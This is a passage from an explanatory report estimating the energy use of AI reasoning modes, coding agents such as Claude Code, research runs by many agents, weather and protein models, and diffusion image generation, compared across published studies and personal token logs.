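| Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B | Questions, mode | Large | 23 |
| AI Energy Score, average | Mode, some models | 1 | 30 |
| Yang and Armour, average | Mode only | Large | 3.7 |

The lower ratio is consistent with the Michigan result. A model with reasoning off still writes out its working on a hard problem, whereas a conversational prompt may need only a paragraph, so much of the 25-fold gap probably comes from the difference in questions. The 3.7 ratio also depends on Yang and Armour's limits on answer length, which ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens across benchmarks. With reasoning on, 17% of answers reached the limit, compared with 3% with it off, so the ratio would have been higher without limits.

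*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a similar test on mathematics problems with one model. For problems from AIME, an American school competition, switching reasoning on raised the average answer from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens. Whole-server energy rose from 178 to 313 kilojoules (50 to 87 Wh). Energy per token changed by less than 0.4%, so almost all of the increase came from the extra text.

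These totals are far above the Michigan figures, even allowing for the wider boundary. The GPUs alone used about 17.5 joules per token, compared with 0.312 for Qwen 3 32B, which suggests the server was handling very few requests at a time. That would also explain why longer answers did not raise the energy per token.

In the same test, harder problems took more energy. With reasoning on, the model wrote 5.8 times as many tokens for an AIME problem as for one from MATH-500, an easier set, and used 5.8 times as much energy. The subject of a question does not change the computation needed per token, so for a given model and server, the energy used for an answer depends on the length of the reasoning.

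Token count is a weaker guide to energy use when comparing different models. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by the number of tokens they generated put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. One Gemma model used 23 times as much energy as another that generated nearly the same number of tokens.

Training a model to reason also takes more computation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) compares two versions of the open model Olmo 3 32B and finds that the reasoning version processed 33 times as many tokens as the other during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its results.

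### Shorter and adjustable reasoning

The extra energy does not always produce a better answer. In the Oxford tests, reasoning raised the average score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100, but 8 of the 44 model versions scored lower with it on. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. Some of the Qwen losses came from the limits on length, because an answer cut off before its conclusion counted as wrong. In the four worst cases, between 25% and 62% of answers hit the limit. Models that already scored well without reasoning tended to gain the least.

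Many services now let users choose how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, OpenAI's reasoning models have effort settings from none to max, and Anthropic's and Google's models have similar controls. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort setting went from 25 to 100. The model produced about 2.5 times as many output tokens at the higher setting. On a busy server, its energy use probably rose by more than that, since later tokens take more energy to generate than earlier ones.

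The AI Energy Score leaderboard lists energy figures for the reasoning effort settings of OpenAI's two open models. The figures cover only the GPUs and use a batch size of one, so the differences between settings are more informative than the absolute values.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.14 Wh | 4.12 Wh | 5.51 Wh |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.31 Wh | 6.59 Wh | 8.50 Wh |

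The smaller model used 4.9 times as much energy at high effort as at low effort, while the larger model used only 1.6 times as much. At high effort, the smaller model used slightly more energy than the larger model did at low effort.

A moderate amount of reasoning may give the most correct answers per unit of energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports tests of two small models with different limits on reasoning length. For Qwen3-1.7B, raising the limit from the shortest setting to about 4,000 tokens multiplied accuracy by 4.7 and energy by 3.4. At the longest limit, energy was 25 times as high as at the shortest, and accuracy per joule was only 60% as high. The other model, which has 8 billion weights, also had its highest accuracy per joule at an intermediate limit, about 3,500 tokens.

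Accuracy per joule is not always the right target, however. Yang and Armour avoided such ratios because they can favour a model that uses little energy but gets most questions wrong. Someone who needs a hard problem solved may accept much higher energy use, but how much accuracy the extra energy adds depends on the model. When the researchers doubled the token limit for the last time, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning needed 1 Wh for each additional point on AIME, and GLM-5.3-Flash needed 239 Wh.

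Choosing a different model can save more energy than shortening the reasoning. In each of the three size classes that Yang and Armour tested, a model with reasoning off came within five points of the highest score and used a quarter to a sixth of the energy. In the most extreme case, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B with reasoning off and scored about two points lower.

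## Eight weeks of work with a coding agent

AI coding tools range from autocompletion, which finishes the line a programmer is typing, to agents that work on a program for hours. Completing a few lines uses the least energy because the model writes so little. Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token for ordinary conversation on a busy chip. At that rate, 50 tokens of code would take about 8 joules, or 0.002 Wh. This is a rough estimate, since the tool also sends the surrounding code for the model to read.

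Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured slightly larger jobs in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*. They gave an open model with 30 billion weights 77 short problems, each a function to write or a question to answer from a database. The median energy per completed problem was 0.24 to 0.27 Wh, depending on the number format of the weights. Google's median chat prompt also used 0.24 Wh, but the match is a coincidence. The coding figure covers only the GPU and ordinary processors of a single-user machine, while Google's covers shared machines and data centre overhead.

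Longer jobs use far more electricity. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, published an unusually detailed record of his own use in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, summer 2026). Between May 31 and July 25 he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. He estimates that this work took about 170 kWh of data centre electricity (range 70 to 330 kWh), or about 150 Wh per prompt.

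### What the logs recorded

Claude Code saves a transcript of every session to the user's computer, including the number of tokens in each call to the model, so Hausfather could count his tokens instead of estimating them.

| | Eight weeks | Per prompt | Per model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Over 14,000 | 12 | – |
| All tokens | 3.2 billion | 2.9 million | About 230,000 |
| Output tokens | About 13 million | About 11,000 | About 900 |

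Claude Code logs each response on several lines and repeats the full token count on every line, so adding up the lines overstates the total by a factor of about 2.2. Claude, which helped with the analysis, also read two copies of every file, which doubled its first estimate. Hausfather noticed only because the numbers seemed too high.

Output, the text and code the model wrote, made up 0.4% of the tokens. About 96% were cache reads, in which the model rereads text it has already processed.

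### How an agent rereads its context

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so each call has to contain the whole conversation. Simon Couch, who develops software for working with language models, gives an example in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026). He asked Claude Code to familiarise itself with a project, and the work went as follows:

1. Claude Code sent the request along with its standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. In Couch's set-up, these came to about 22,000 tokens before he typed anything.
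2. The model replied with requests for tools, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. Claude Code ran the commands on his laptop, added the results to the conversation and sent the whole conversation back.
4. The model read everything again and asked for more tools. The cycle repeated until it had seen enough to write a summary.

One typed message can set off five or ten of these calls. If the first call contains S tokens and each later call adds A more, the input over n calls comes to

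**tokens read = n × S + A × n × (n − 1) / 2**

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. The table shows the effect for a conversation that starts at 20,000 tokens and gains 2,000 with each call.

| Calls | Length of the conversation | Tokens read in total | Share read before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |
| 12 | 42,000 | 372,000 | 89% |
| 24 | 66,000 | 1.0 million | 94% |
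| 100 | 218,000 | 11.9 million | 98% |

These sizes are illustrative, but the last row is close to Hausfather's median session, which had more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens. Long sessions like this explain why cache reads made up nearly all of his total.

The server keeps the key-value cache from one call to the next, so it does not process the old text from scratch each time. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to read from the cache and 25% more than the normal price to write new text to it. Caching lowers the bill, but as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, it does not reduce the number of tokens processed.

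A cache read also takes some energy, because the chip goes through the stored results again for every token it writes.

### From tokens to kilowatt-hours

Hausfather had recorded token counts but had to assume the energy used per token, because Anthropic has published no energy figures for its models. Hausfather applied three sets of conversion factors: one from the carbon accounting company Watershed, one worked out by Couch, and one from claude-carbon, a tool that infers energy from Anthropic's prices.

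The result depends heavily on how much energy a cache read takes. Hausfather's main estimate assumes that it takes 10% of the energy of a fresh input token, in line with the relative price. He used 1% and 25% as the lower and upper limits.

| Energy of a cache read, relative to fresh input | Average day | Eight weeks | Per prompt | Cache reads' share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 kWh | About 70 kWh | 60 Wh | About 17% |
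| 10% | 3.0 kWh | About 170 kWh | 150 Wh | About 67% |
| 25% | 5.9 kWh | About 330 kWh | 290 Wh | About 83% |

The shares in the last column follow from his three daily totals, which lie almost exactly on a straight line:

**daily energy = 1.0 kWh + 20 kWh × relative energy of a cache read**

The 1.0 kWh covers fresh input, cache writes and output. The 20 kWh is the energy the cache reads would have used if the server had reprocessed all that text each time. On these assumptions, the same work without caching would have taken about 21 kWh a day.

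Prices are weak evidence for the right ratio, because providers set them to suit their business. The ratio is probably not fixed either, since the energy of a cache read varies with how many tokens the call writes. After the same long conversation, a call that writes 2,000 tokens makes the chip go through the stored results 2,000 times and one that writes 20 tokens does so 20 times, but both are recorded as the same number of cache reads.

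The 70 to 330 kWh range covers all three sets of factors, but they are not independent. Couch's factors and claude-carbon's both rely on Anthropic's prices, and both assume about 10% for cache reads. The true total could lie outside the range.

### Couch's estimate: 41 Wh a session

Couch had made a similar calculation in January 2026, from the logs of 8,825 calls. His median session had 24 calls and 592,439 tokens, and he estimates that it used 41 Wh. On a median day, he used about 1,300 Wh. He typically programs for a few hours a day with two or three agents running at once.

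Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4o uses 40 Wh to process a 100,000-token prompt and generate an answer of about 530 tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, so he assumed the same ratio for energy. That gives 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. He also used prices to estimate the energy for cache reads (39 Wh per million tokens) and cache writes (490 Wh per million).

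A 10,000-token prompt would have given factors about half as large. Couch chose the higher ones because he often works with long conversations, and he describes the result as pessimistic. He also had to assume that Claude Opus 4.5, the model he mostly used, takes about as much energy per token as GPT-4o.

As a check, Couch divided his daily energy use by his daily spending on tokens and got about 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, Anthropic's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion would correspond to about 85 megawatts of continuous power for inference. A researcher at Epoch AI had estimated at least 80 megawatts. The agreement suggests that the order of magnitude is right, but subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than Couch's calculation assumes.

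Couch's median session works out at 69 Wh per million tokens, and Hausfather's eight weeks at 53 Wh. A third Claude Code user, in the blog post *AI and Energy*, estimates that nearly two billion tokens in a month used 100 kWh, or about 50 Wh per million. The estimates of energy per token are similar partly because Couch and Hausfather made similar assumptions.

The sessions differ much more. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, 15 times as much as Couch's, because it processed about 17 times as many tokens. He was running large data analyses in which the main agent started many subagents. Their daily energy use differs less, with 3.0 kWh for Hausfather's average day and 1.3 kWh for Couch's median day.

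Differences in use do not explain every gap between estimates. Hausfather also cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that gives about 459 Wh for a Claude Opus session of 100,000 tokens. If the 100,000 tokens include cache reads, the calculator assumes more than 80 times as much energy per token as Hausfather does. The two estimates would be much closer if the count includes only the text that the agent writes.

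### The IEA's agent with four to six calls

In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates the energy an agent uses on a much smaller task, making four to six calls in sequence. The estimate is 1.14 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with it, counting only the GPUs.

The IEA estimated the agent's energy use rather than measuring it. It took AI Energy Score's results for a single answer from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama (0.05 Wh without reasoning and 7.6 Wh with it) and scaled them up for the larger number of tokens. Because that benchmark uses a batch size of one, the estimates are too high for a busy server, and the IEA presents them as orders of magnitude. Ritchie doubles the 50 Wh to 100 Wh to cover the whole facility, and calculates that 24 such tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh.

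| Estimate | Unit | Model calls | Tokens | Energy | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, without reasoning | Task | 4–6 | Not stated | 1.14 Wh | GPUs only |
| IEA, with reasoning | Task | 4–6 | Not stated | 50 Wh | GPUs only |
| Couch | Median session | 24 | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | Data centre |
| Hausfather | Average prompt | 12 | 2.9 million | 150 Wh | Data centre |
| Hausfather | Median session | Over 100 | About 10 million | 600 Wh | Data centre |

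The IEA's task with reasoning appears to use slightly more energy than Couch's whole session, even though it makes about a fifth as many calls. The IEA's task uses that energy for long chains of reasoning on a chip that serves one request at a time. Couch assigned little energy to cache reads, which made up most of his session's tokens.

The IEA's figure with reasoning is about 10 Wh per call and Hausfather's is about 12 Wh, but they have little in common. Hausfather's calls used a lot of energy because they averaged 230,000 tokens, and his figure includes the whole data centre.

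### Token use on standard tasks

Personal logs cannot separate the effect of the user from the effects of the task and the model. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran each of eight models four times on the same 500 tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works.

On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding question that the model answered in a single reply. Energy use does not rise in the same proportion, because cache reads take less energy than other tokens. In a detailed analysis of one model, they were the largest category of tokens at every stage of the work. Hausfather's average prompt used about 2,900 times as many tokens as a simple chat exchange, but only about 600 times as much energy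 by his main estimate.

Token use also varied between attempts at the same task and between models. Of a model's four runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average, and the gap remained on the tasks that every model solved.

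The difficulty of a task was a poor predictor of its token use. Of the tasks that experts expected a person to finish within 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models also consistently underestimated their own token use, and the correlation between predicted and actual counts was at most 0.39.

Using more tokens did not reliably produce better results. Accuracy rose slightly between the run that used the fewest tokens and the next lowest, then levelled off. In the runs that used the most tokens, the agents more often viewed and edited the same files again, which lengthened the conversation without necessarily bringing the solution closer.

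### Why a prompt is a poor unit for agents

A chat prompt usually leads to one answer, so energy per prompt is a reasonable measure. With an agent, the same work can give different figures depending on how the user divides it into prompts. Someone who gives three instructions in one message will use about three times as much energy per prompt as someone who sends them separately. A short request also uses more energy late in a session, because the model has to process a long conversation again. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips.

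His statement that an agent prompt uses 600 times as much energy as a chat prompt is also flawed because it compares his average with Google's median. Hausfather's prompts used about 200 times as much as the average of 0.73 Wh in the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, which includes spare capacity. Fast Company Middle East wrongly described his 150 Wh as the median and overstated it a thousandfold by giving it in kilowatt-hours.

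Sessions are not a consistent unit either, since energy per session differs 15-fold between Couch and Hausfather. Energy per million tokens varies less, but it depends on the share of tokens that are cache reads and doesn't measure how much work the agent completed.

### A year of heavy use

If the eight weeks were typical, Hausfather would use about 1.1 megawatt-hours of electricity a year (0.4 to 2.2), roughly a tenth as much as an average US household. At the US average grid intensity of 341 g per kWh, that causes about 370 kg of CO₂e (150 to 730), which is about 2% of an average American's emissions and about half those of a return flight between San Francisco and New York. These estimates cover only data centre electricity, not his laptop or the manufacture of the hardware.

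The electricity supply could change the result as much as the energy assumptions do. Anthropic does not disclose where its data centres are or what powers them, so Hausfather used the national average. He calculates that largely clean power would cut his emissions by about 90%. Sending simple tasks to a smaller model would also reduce them, since he estimates that small models use a fifth to a seventh as much energy per token.

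Few people use agents as much as Hausfather, who places software engineers, researchers and data analysts like himself far above the typical user. On his heaviest day, several agents working in parallel on a large geographical analysis used about 11 kWh, more than three times his daily average. Couch also describes himself as an extreme user. Hunner (2026) puts Couch's 1,300 Wh a day at 3.7% of average US electricity generation per person. On the same basis, Hausfather's average day comes to 8.6%.

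People who calculate their own footprint probably have reason to think it is large, so multiplying either figure by the number of Claude Code users would overstate the total. Using a typical person's footprint instead would understate it, just as using Google's median prompt does for chat. Hausfather expects heavy use to become more common as agents improve.

### Energy per finished task

The best unit for comparing agents is the finished task, with the energy of failed attempts included. Abkin and colleagues add up the energy of all attempts and divide it by the number of successes. This is equivalent to

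**energy per finished task = successful attempt + failed attempt × (1 − p) / p**

Here p is the success rate, and the other two terms are the average energy of a successful attempt and of a failed one. The energy per finished task includes an average of one failed attempt when half of all attempts succeed, and three when a quarter succeed.

Failed attempts can also use more resources than successful ones. In SWE-Effi, a benchmark cited in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), they used four times as much on average. If the same ratio held for energy and half the attempts failed, a finished task would take five times as much energy as one successful attempt. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, the difference varied by model. On tasks that every model failed, GPT-5 used under 0.5 million more tokens than on tasks that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more.

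Researchers have measured energy per finished task, but only for small open models. In *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs*, Abkin, Flesher and colleagues (2026) ran up to 16 agents at a time on a single A100 chip. The agents used Devstral Small, a coding model with 24 billion weights, on eight data-analysis tasks and eight software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran all 16 tasks six times, making 96 attempts in each configuration.

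Across six configurations, 37 to 50 attempts succeeded, and each finished task took 25 to 37 Wh. The energy figures include the GPU and ordinary processors, even while they were running tools or waiting, but not the rest of the server or cooling.

The average combines two kinds of task that differ greatly in energy use. In the lowest-energy configuration, only 6 of the 48 successes were software repairs, but repairs produced most of the output. If repairs used between half and all of the energy, each successful one used roughly 100 to 200 Wh.

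Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, did better on the same tasks. With four agents running at once and in its best number format, it completed 124 of 176 attempts and used 9 Wh per finished task. The comparison is approximate because the software and settings differed.

Reducing the energy of each call can increase the energy needed to finish a task. Storing Devstral's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 cut the energy of identical calls by about a quarter. But with four agents running, the 4-bit version wrote about twice as much text and completed fewer tasks, so each finished task took 49% more energy. In one attempt, it sent the same invalid request to a tool until it reached the limit of 250 responses. The 8-bit version made a similar mistake, corrected it and finished in four responses.

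Other studies have measured energy per attempt, with very different results. *AgentStop* (2026) ran an agent on an Apple M1 Max, a laptop chip, and found that a failed SWE-bench task wasted about 3 Wh. *Where Does the Energy Go?* ran an agent on a server with two large GPUs and reports 830 Wh (2,989 kilojoules) per SWE-bench task. That figure covers the whole server, which drew about 1,400 watts on average. The study gives no success rate.

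Much of that 830 Wh comes from running one agent alone on a powerful machine. The two GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was working and about 150 watts while it waited for tools, and the CPUs stayed active throughout. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server used when busy with chat requests. At the busy server's rate, the same output would have taken about 13 Wh, but that estimate leaves out the extra energy needed for an agent's long conversations.

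These sources give no comparable figure for Claude Code, because Anthropic publishes no energy data and neither Couch nor Hausfather reports how many tasks succeeded. Cost in dollars is a rough substitute. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold depending on which program ran the agent, with the same model. It also cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to look for the missing text.

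## Research runs by many agents, and specialised scientific models

Scientists also use coding agents for research, on jobs that range from a single calculation to a search by hundreds of agents. Token counts are available for two examples from autumn 2026, but energy measurements are not. Applying the energy per token that Couch assumed for Claude Code to those counts gives a rough estimate of the energy each job used.

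### Physics problems for under $3 each

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem requires an agent to find a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions and write a program to solve them. One of the physicists behind the original calculation took about a day to do this.

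With web search allowed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116.28, or $2.33 per problem attempted. Couch spent $15 to $20 on a typical day, so his estimate works out at 65 to 87 Wh per dollar. At that ratio, a $2.33 problem would use 150 to 200 Wh, and a $3 problem at most about 260 Wh.

The token counts give a lower figure of about 85 Wh per problem, based on Couch's energy per token. For each problem, Astra read about 59,000 tokens of new input and 671,000 from the cache, and wrote 18,000. The average science question answered in a single reply took 2.2 Wh. Both figures include data centre overhead.

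Both estimates leave out the cloud computers that ran the agents' programs. Each task had two virtual processors and, in most cases, an eight-hour limit.

### Why price is a poor guide to energy

The table applies both methods to all five agents, using 75 Wh per dollar for the price method.

| Agent's model | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem | Energy from price | Energy from tokens |
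|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.7 million | $2.33 | 170 Wh | 85 Wh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 4.2 million | $4.81 | 360 Wh | 520 Wh |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 12.1 million | $1.90 | 140 Wh | 990 Wh |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 20.5 million | $0.75 | 60 Wh | 1,770 Wh |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 19.4 million | $6.23 | 470 Wh | 1,240 Wh |

DeepSeek has the lowest estimated energy use of the five models when the estimate is based on price, and the highest when it is based on tokens. The token method probably overstates DeepSeek's use, because it assumes that all five models use the same energy per token. But even at a seventh of that energy per token, the lowest ratio Hausfather assumed for small models, DeepSeek would use about 250 Wh per problem, still three times the token estimate for Astra.

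Couch's ratio also depends on Anthropic's prices, because he used them to scale his energy estimates. Every dollar spent on Claude Opus 4.5 therefore works out at about 78 Wh, whatever the mix of tokens. The ratio has no clear meaning for a model with different prices.

Discounts add to the problem. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 for a GLM subscription that covered two rounds of the test, one with web search and one without. At pay-as-you-go rates, the same computing would have cost $683.

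Prices also vary widely between models from the same company. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on whole research tasks instead of single calculations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an average of 108 steps and 1.7 hours per task and cost $26.91, while its GPT-5.6 Luna took 197 steps and one hour and cost $0.68. Couch's ratio would give about 2 kWh per task for Astra and 50 Wh for Luna. The cheaper model may well use less energy per step, but the 40-fold difference in price does not show how much less.

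### A 21-hour search for enzymes

Anthropic's enzyme search was a much larger job. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues used instances of Claude Code to search 1.9 billion protein clusters for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. The agents filed 19 reports for people to check.

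A rough estimate of the search's energy use is 2 to 20 megawatt-hours (MWh). This is based on all 949 sessions lasting the full 21.5 hours, or about 20,400 agent-hours in total, and each agent keeping 0.1 to 1 kW of equipment busy. The power range is a guess, and the result is almost certainly too high. Many sessions must have been shorter, because agents opened new tasks as they went, and a server handles requests from many agents at once.

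The token count gives much lower estimates.

| Assumption | Energy |
|---|---|
| All tokens were cache reads, at 39 Wh per million | 8 kWh |
| Same mix of tokens as Couch's median session, at 69 Wh per million | 15 kWh |
| All tokens were output, at 1,950 Wh per million | 420 kWh |
| Every agent used 0.1 to 1 kW for 21.5 hours | 2,000–20,000 kWh |

Constantin does not say whether the 215.6 million tokens include cache reads. The total averages only 227,000 tokens per session, less than 40% of Couch's median, so it may exclude them. If so, and if these agents reread as much text as Hausfather's did, the search used about 330 kWh.

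The speed of the search also suggests that it used hundreds of kilowatt-hours at most. It averaged about 2,800 tokens a second, slightly more than the 2,300 for the eight-chip, 7.1 kW server in the Microsoft estimate for chat queries. Such a server would use about 190 kWh, excluding cooling, to generate all 215.6 million tokens as output.

The search used Claude Mythos 5, which may need more energy per token than the models behind these figures. But if the token count is complete, the average token would have had to take nearly five times the energy Couch assumes for an output token for the search to reach 2 MWh. On the average US grid, at 341 g per kWh, using 15 to 420 kWh would cause 5 to 140 kg of CO₂e. These estimates don't cover the laboratory tests that followed or the ordinary processors that searched the database.

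### The year's large mathematical proofs

Less information is available about the computing behind the year's best-known mathematical proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. An internal system produced the proof, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives headline figures of 10,000 agents and 88 hours.

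If every agent ran throughout, that makes 880,000 agent-hours, 43 times as many as in the enzyme search. At 0.1 to 1 kW each, the agents would have used 88 to 880 MWh. Scaling up the token-based estimate for the enzyme search, 8 to 420 kWh, gives 0.4 to 18 MWh. This second range could be too low, because agents working on a proof may write much more text per hour than agents searching a database. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so the number of agents is almost useless for estimating energy use.

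Even less information is available about the energy used to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, did not disclose how much of the company's computing power the work took, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026).

### Weather and protein models

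Many scientific AI models do not process language. AIFS, a weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), predicts the state of the atmosphere from patterns in past data. A conventional weather model solves the equations of physics at every point on a grid, over many short time steps.

AIFS went into regular operation in February 2025 and uses about a thousandth of the energy of the physics-based system for each forecast, according to ECMWF (2025). Such models can produce a forecast within minutes on one GPU, whereas conventional simulation needs on the order of 1,000 ordinary processors (*AIFS*, 2024).

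Each chip in the eight-chip server above accounts for about 0.9 kW, so as a rough estimate, a forecast that takes one to ten minutes on one such chip would use 15 to 150 Wh, about as much as a physics problem. By ECMWF's factor of 1,000, the conventional forecast would use 15 to 150 kWh.

Part of the saving comes from producing less detail. ECMWF also runs an ensemble version of AIFS, which makes many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. It too uses about a thousandth of the energy of its physics-based counterpart, but its grid spacing is 31 km rather than 9 km. The finer grid has about 12 times as many points at each level of the atmosphere. If energy use were proportional to the number of points, running the physics-based ensemble at 31 km would narrow the gap from 1,000-fold to about 80-fold. The gap at equal resolution is probably smaller still, because a coarser grid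 also allows longer time steps.

AIFS also depends on the conventional system for its starting point, an estimate of the current atmosphere that physics-based software produces from weather observations before each forecast. The comparison covers only the forecast that follows.

Specialised models can also use a lot of energy when a project runs them many times. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which Claude designed proteins that attach to 15 chosen targets. Claude ran open models that predict protein structures and propose new ones. It could spend up to $10,000 per target on rented computing, equivalent to about 2,500 hours on an H100 chip, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026).

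At 0.9 kW per chip, 2,500 chip-hours would use about 2.2 MWh, not counting cooling. This is an upper limit for one target, yet it is five times the highest token-based estimate for the whole enzyme search. It is also about 220 Wh per dollar, three times Couch's ratio, so estimating energy from price would be misleading here too.

Anthropic later used Claude to speed up more than 30 such models, by about four times on average. If the chips drew the same power as before, the same work would take about 0.6 MWh per target.

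### When science counts as code

The energy used by AI for science depends on the task, the model and how many times the model runs. The largest estimate below is about a million times the smallest.

| Work | Energy | Basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One science question, in reasoning mode | 2.2 Wh | Measured chip energy, plus overhead | Data centre |
| One AIFS weather forecast | 15–150 Wh | Assumed power and running time | Server |
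| One physics problem, GPT-6 Astra | 85–200 Wh | Tokens or price | Data centre |
| The whole enzyme search | 8–420 kWh | Tokens | Data centre |
| Protein designs for one target | Up to 2.2 MWh | GPU-hours and assumed power | Server |

An average across these rows would depend almost entirely on how many of each it included. Token use also varies widely between problems in a single test. Claude Opus 5.5 used 35 million tokens on a calculation about magnesium diboride and 0.17 million on a problem about a small magnetic cluster, a 200-fold difference.

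Science also overlaps with code. Chandra and colleagues ran Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Opus in Claude Code. The enzyme search also ran in Claude Code. A company that sorts its electricity use by product would therefore record all this work as code, while a survey of research would record it as science. Adding the two totals would count the same electricity twice. Hausfather's climate analyses and the programming Claude did to speed up the protein models raise the same problem.

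It makes sense to count research by coding agents as code when estimating energy, because the estimate requires token counts whether the agent is fixing a website or solving a physics problem. Token counts do not apply to a weather model, whose energy use depends on its grid, the length of the forecast and the number of runs. The protein project needs one estimate for Claude's tokens and another for the models it ran.

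### Comparing a run with the work it replaces

Whether an agent uses less energy than a human expert depends on what the comparison includes. An agent uses 85 to 200 Wh on a physics problem that takes an expert a day, while a laptop drawing 30 watts for eight hours uses 240 Wh. Counting the expert's heated office and commute would raise the human total. The agent's total would rise with a share of the model's training, and with any time the expert spends at the laptop checking the answer.

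People may also ask more questions when answers are easier to get. Some of the test problems came from research notes that physicists had never bothered to publish, and Chandra and colleagues expect agents to expand the scale and scope of physicists' work. An agent that solves a problem nobody would otherwise have attempted replaces no human work, so all its electricity use is additional.

The enzyme search has no obvious human equivalent, because no team would read through that much DNA data by hand. Anthropic also does not yet know what the enzyme system does.

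Even AIFS, which uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, has not replaced ECMWF's physics-based system. ECMWF runs the two side by side and still needs the physics-based system for high-resolution forecasts. While both produce the same number of forecasts, AIFS adds about 0.1% to the energy used for forecasting. It would save energy only if ECMWF ran fewer physics-based forecasts as a result.

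## A generated image

Most image generators are diffusion models, which remove noise from the whole picture in repeated steps instead of generating tokens one at a time. In one set of tests, a single model used about 0.05 to 3.6 Wh of chip energy per image, depending on its settings.

### From noise to a picture

Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, divide the process into three stages:

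1. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that will guide the image. This happens once.
2. The main network receives a grid of random noise, which stands for the future picture in compressed form. It estimates the noise in the whole grid and removes part of it, then does the same to the result, usually 10 to 50 times in all.
3. A decoder expands the finished grid into pixels. This also happens once.

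The amount of arithmetic is therefore

**computation = text encoding + T × one denoising step + decoding**

Here T is the number of steps. Even with 10 steps, denoising accounts for more than 90% of the computation, so doubling the steps nearly doubles the total.

The network divides a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches and processes them all together. The chip uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of patches, whereas a language model writing for a single user reads its weights again for every token. Image generation therefore keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In tests reported in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium used nearly the chip's maximum power, while the language model Llama 3.1 70B used much less.

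*The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025) reports that neither the length nor the content of a prompt had a statistically significant effect on energy use. Length has little effect because text encoding is a small part of the computation, and some models bring every prompt to a fixed length. Flux, for example, always uses 512 text tokens.

### Steps, resolution and model size

Iyengar and colleagues ran four image models on an A100 chip, one image at a time, and measured the energy the GPU used above its idle level. They varied the number of steps, the resolution and a setting called guidance. With guidance on, the network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and uses the difference to follow the prompt more closely.

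The table shows the two extremes for Qwen-Image, a model with 20 billion weights. The factors for computation come from the paper's formulas.

| | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
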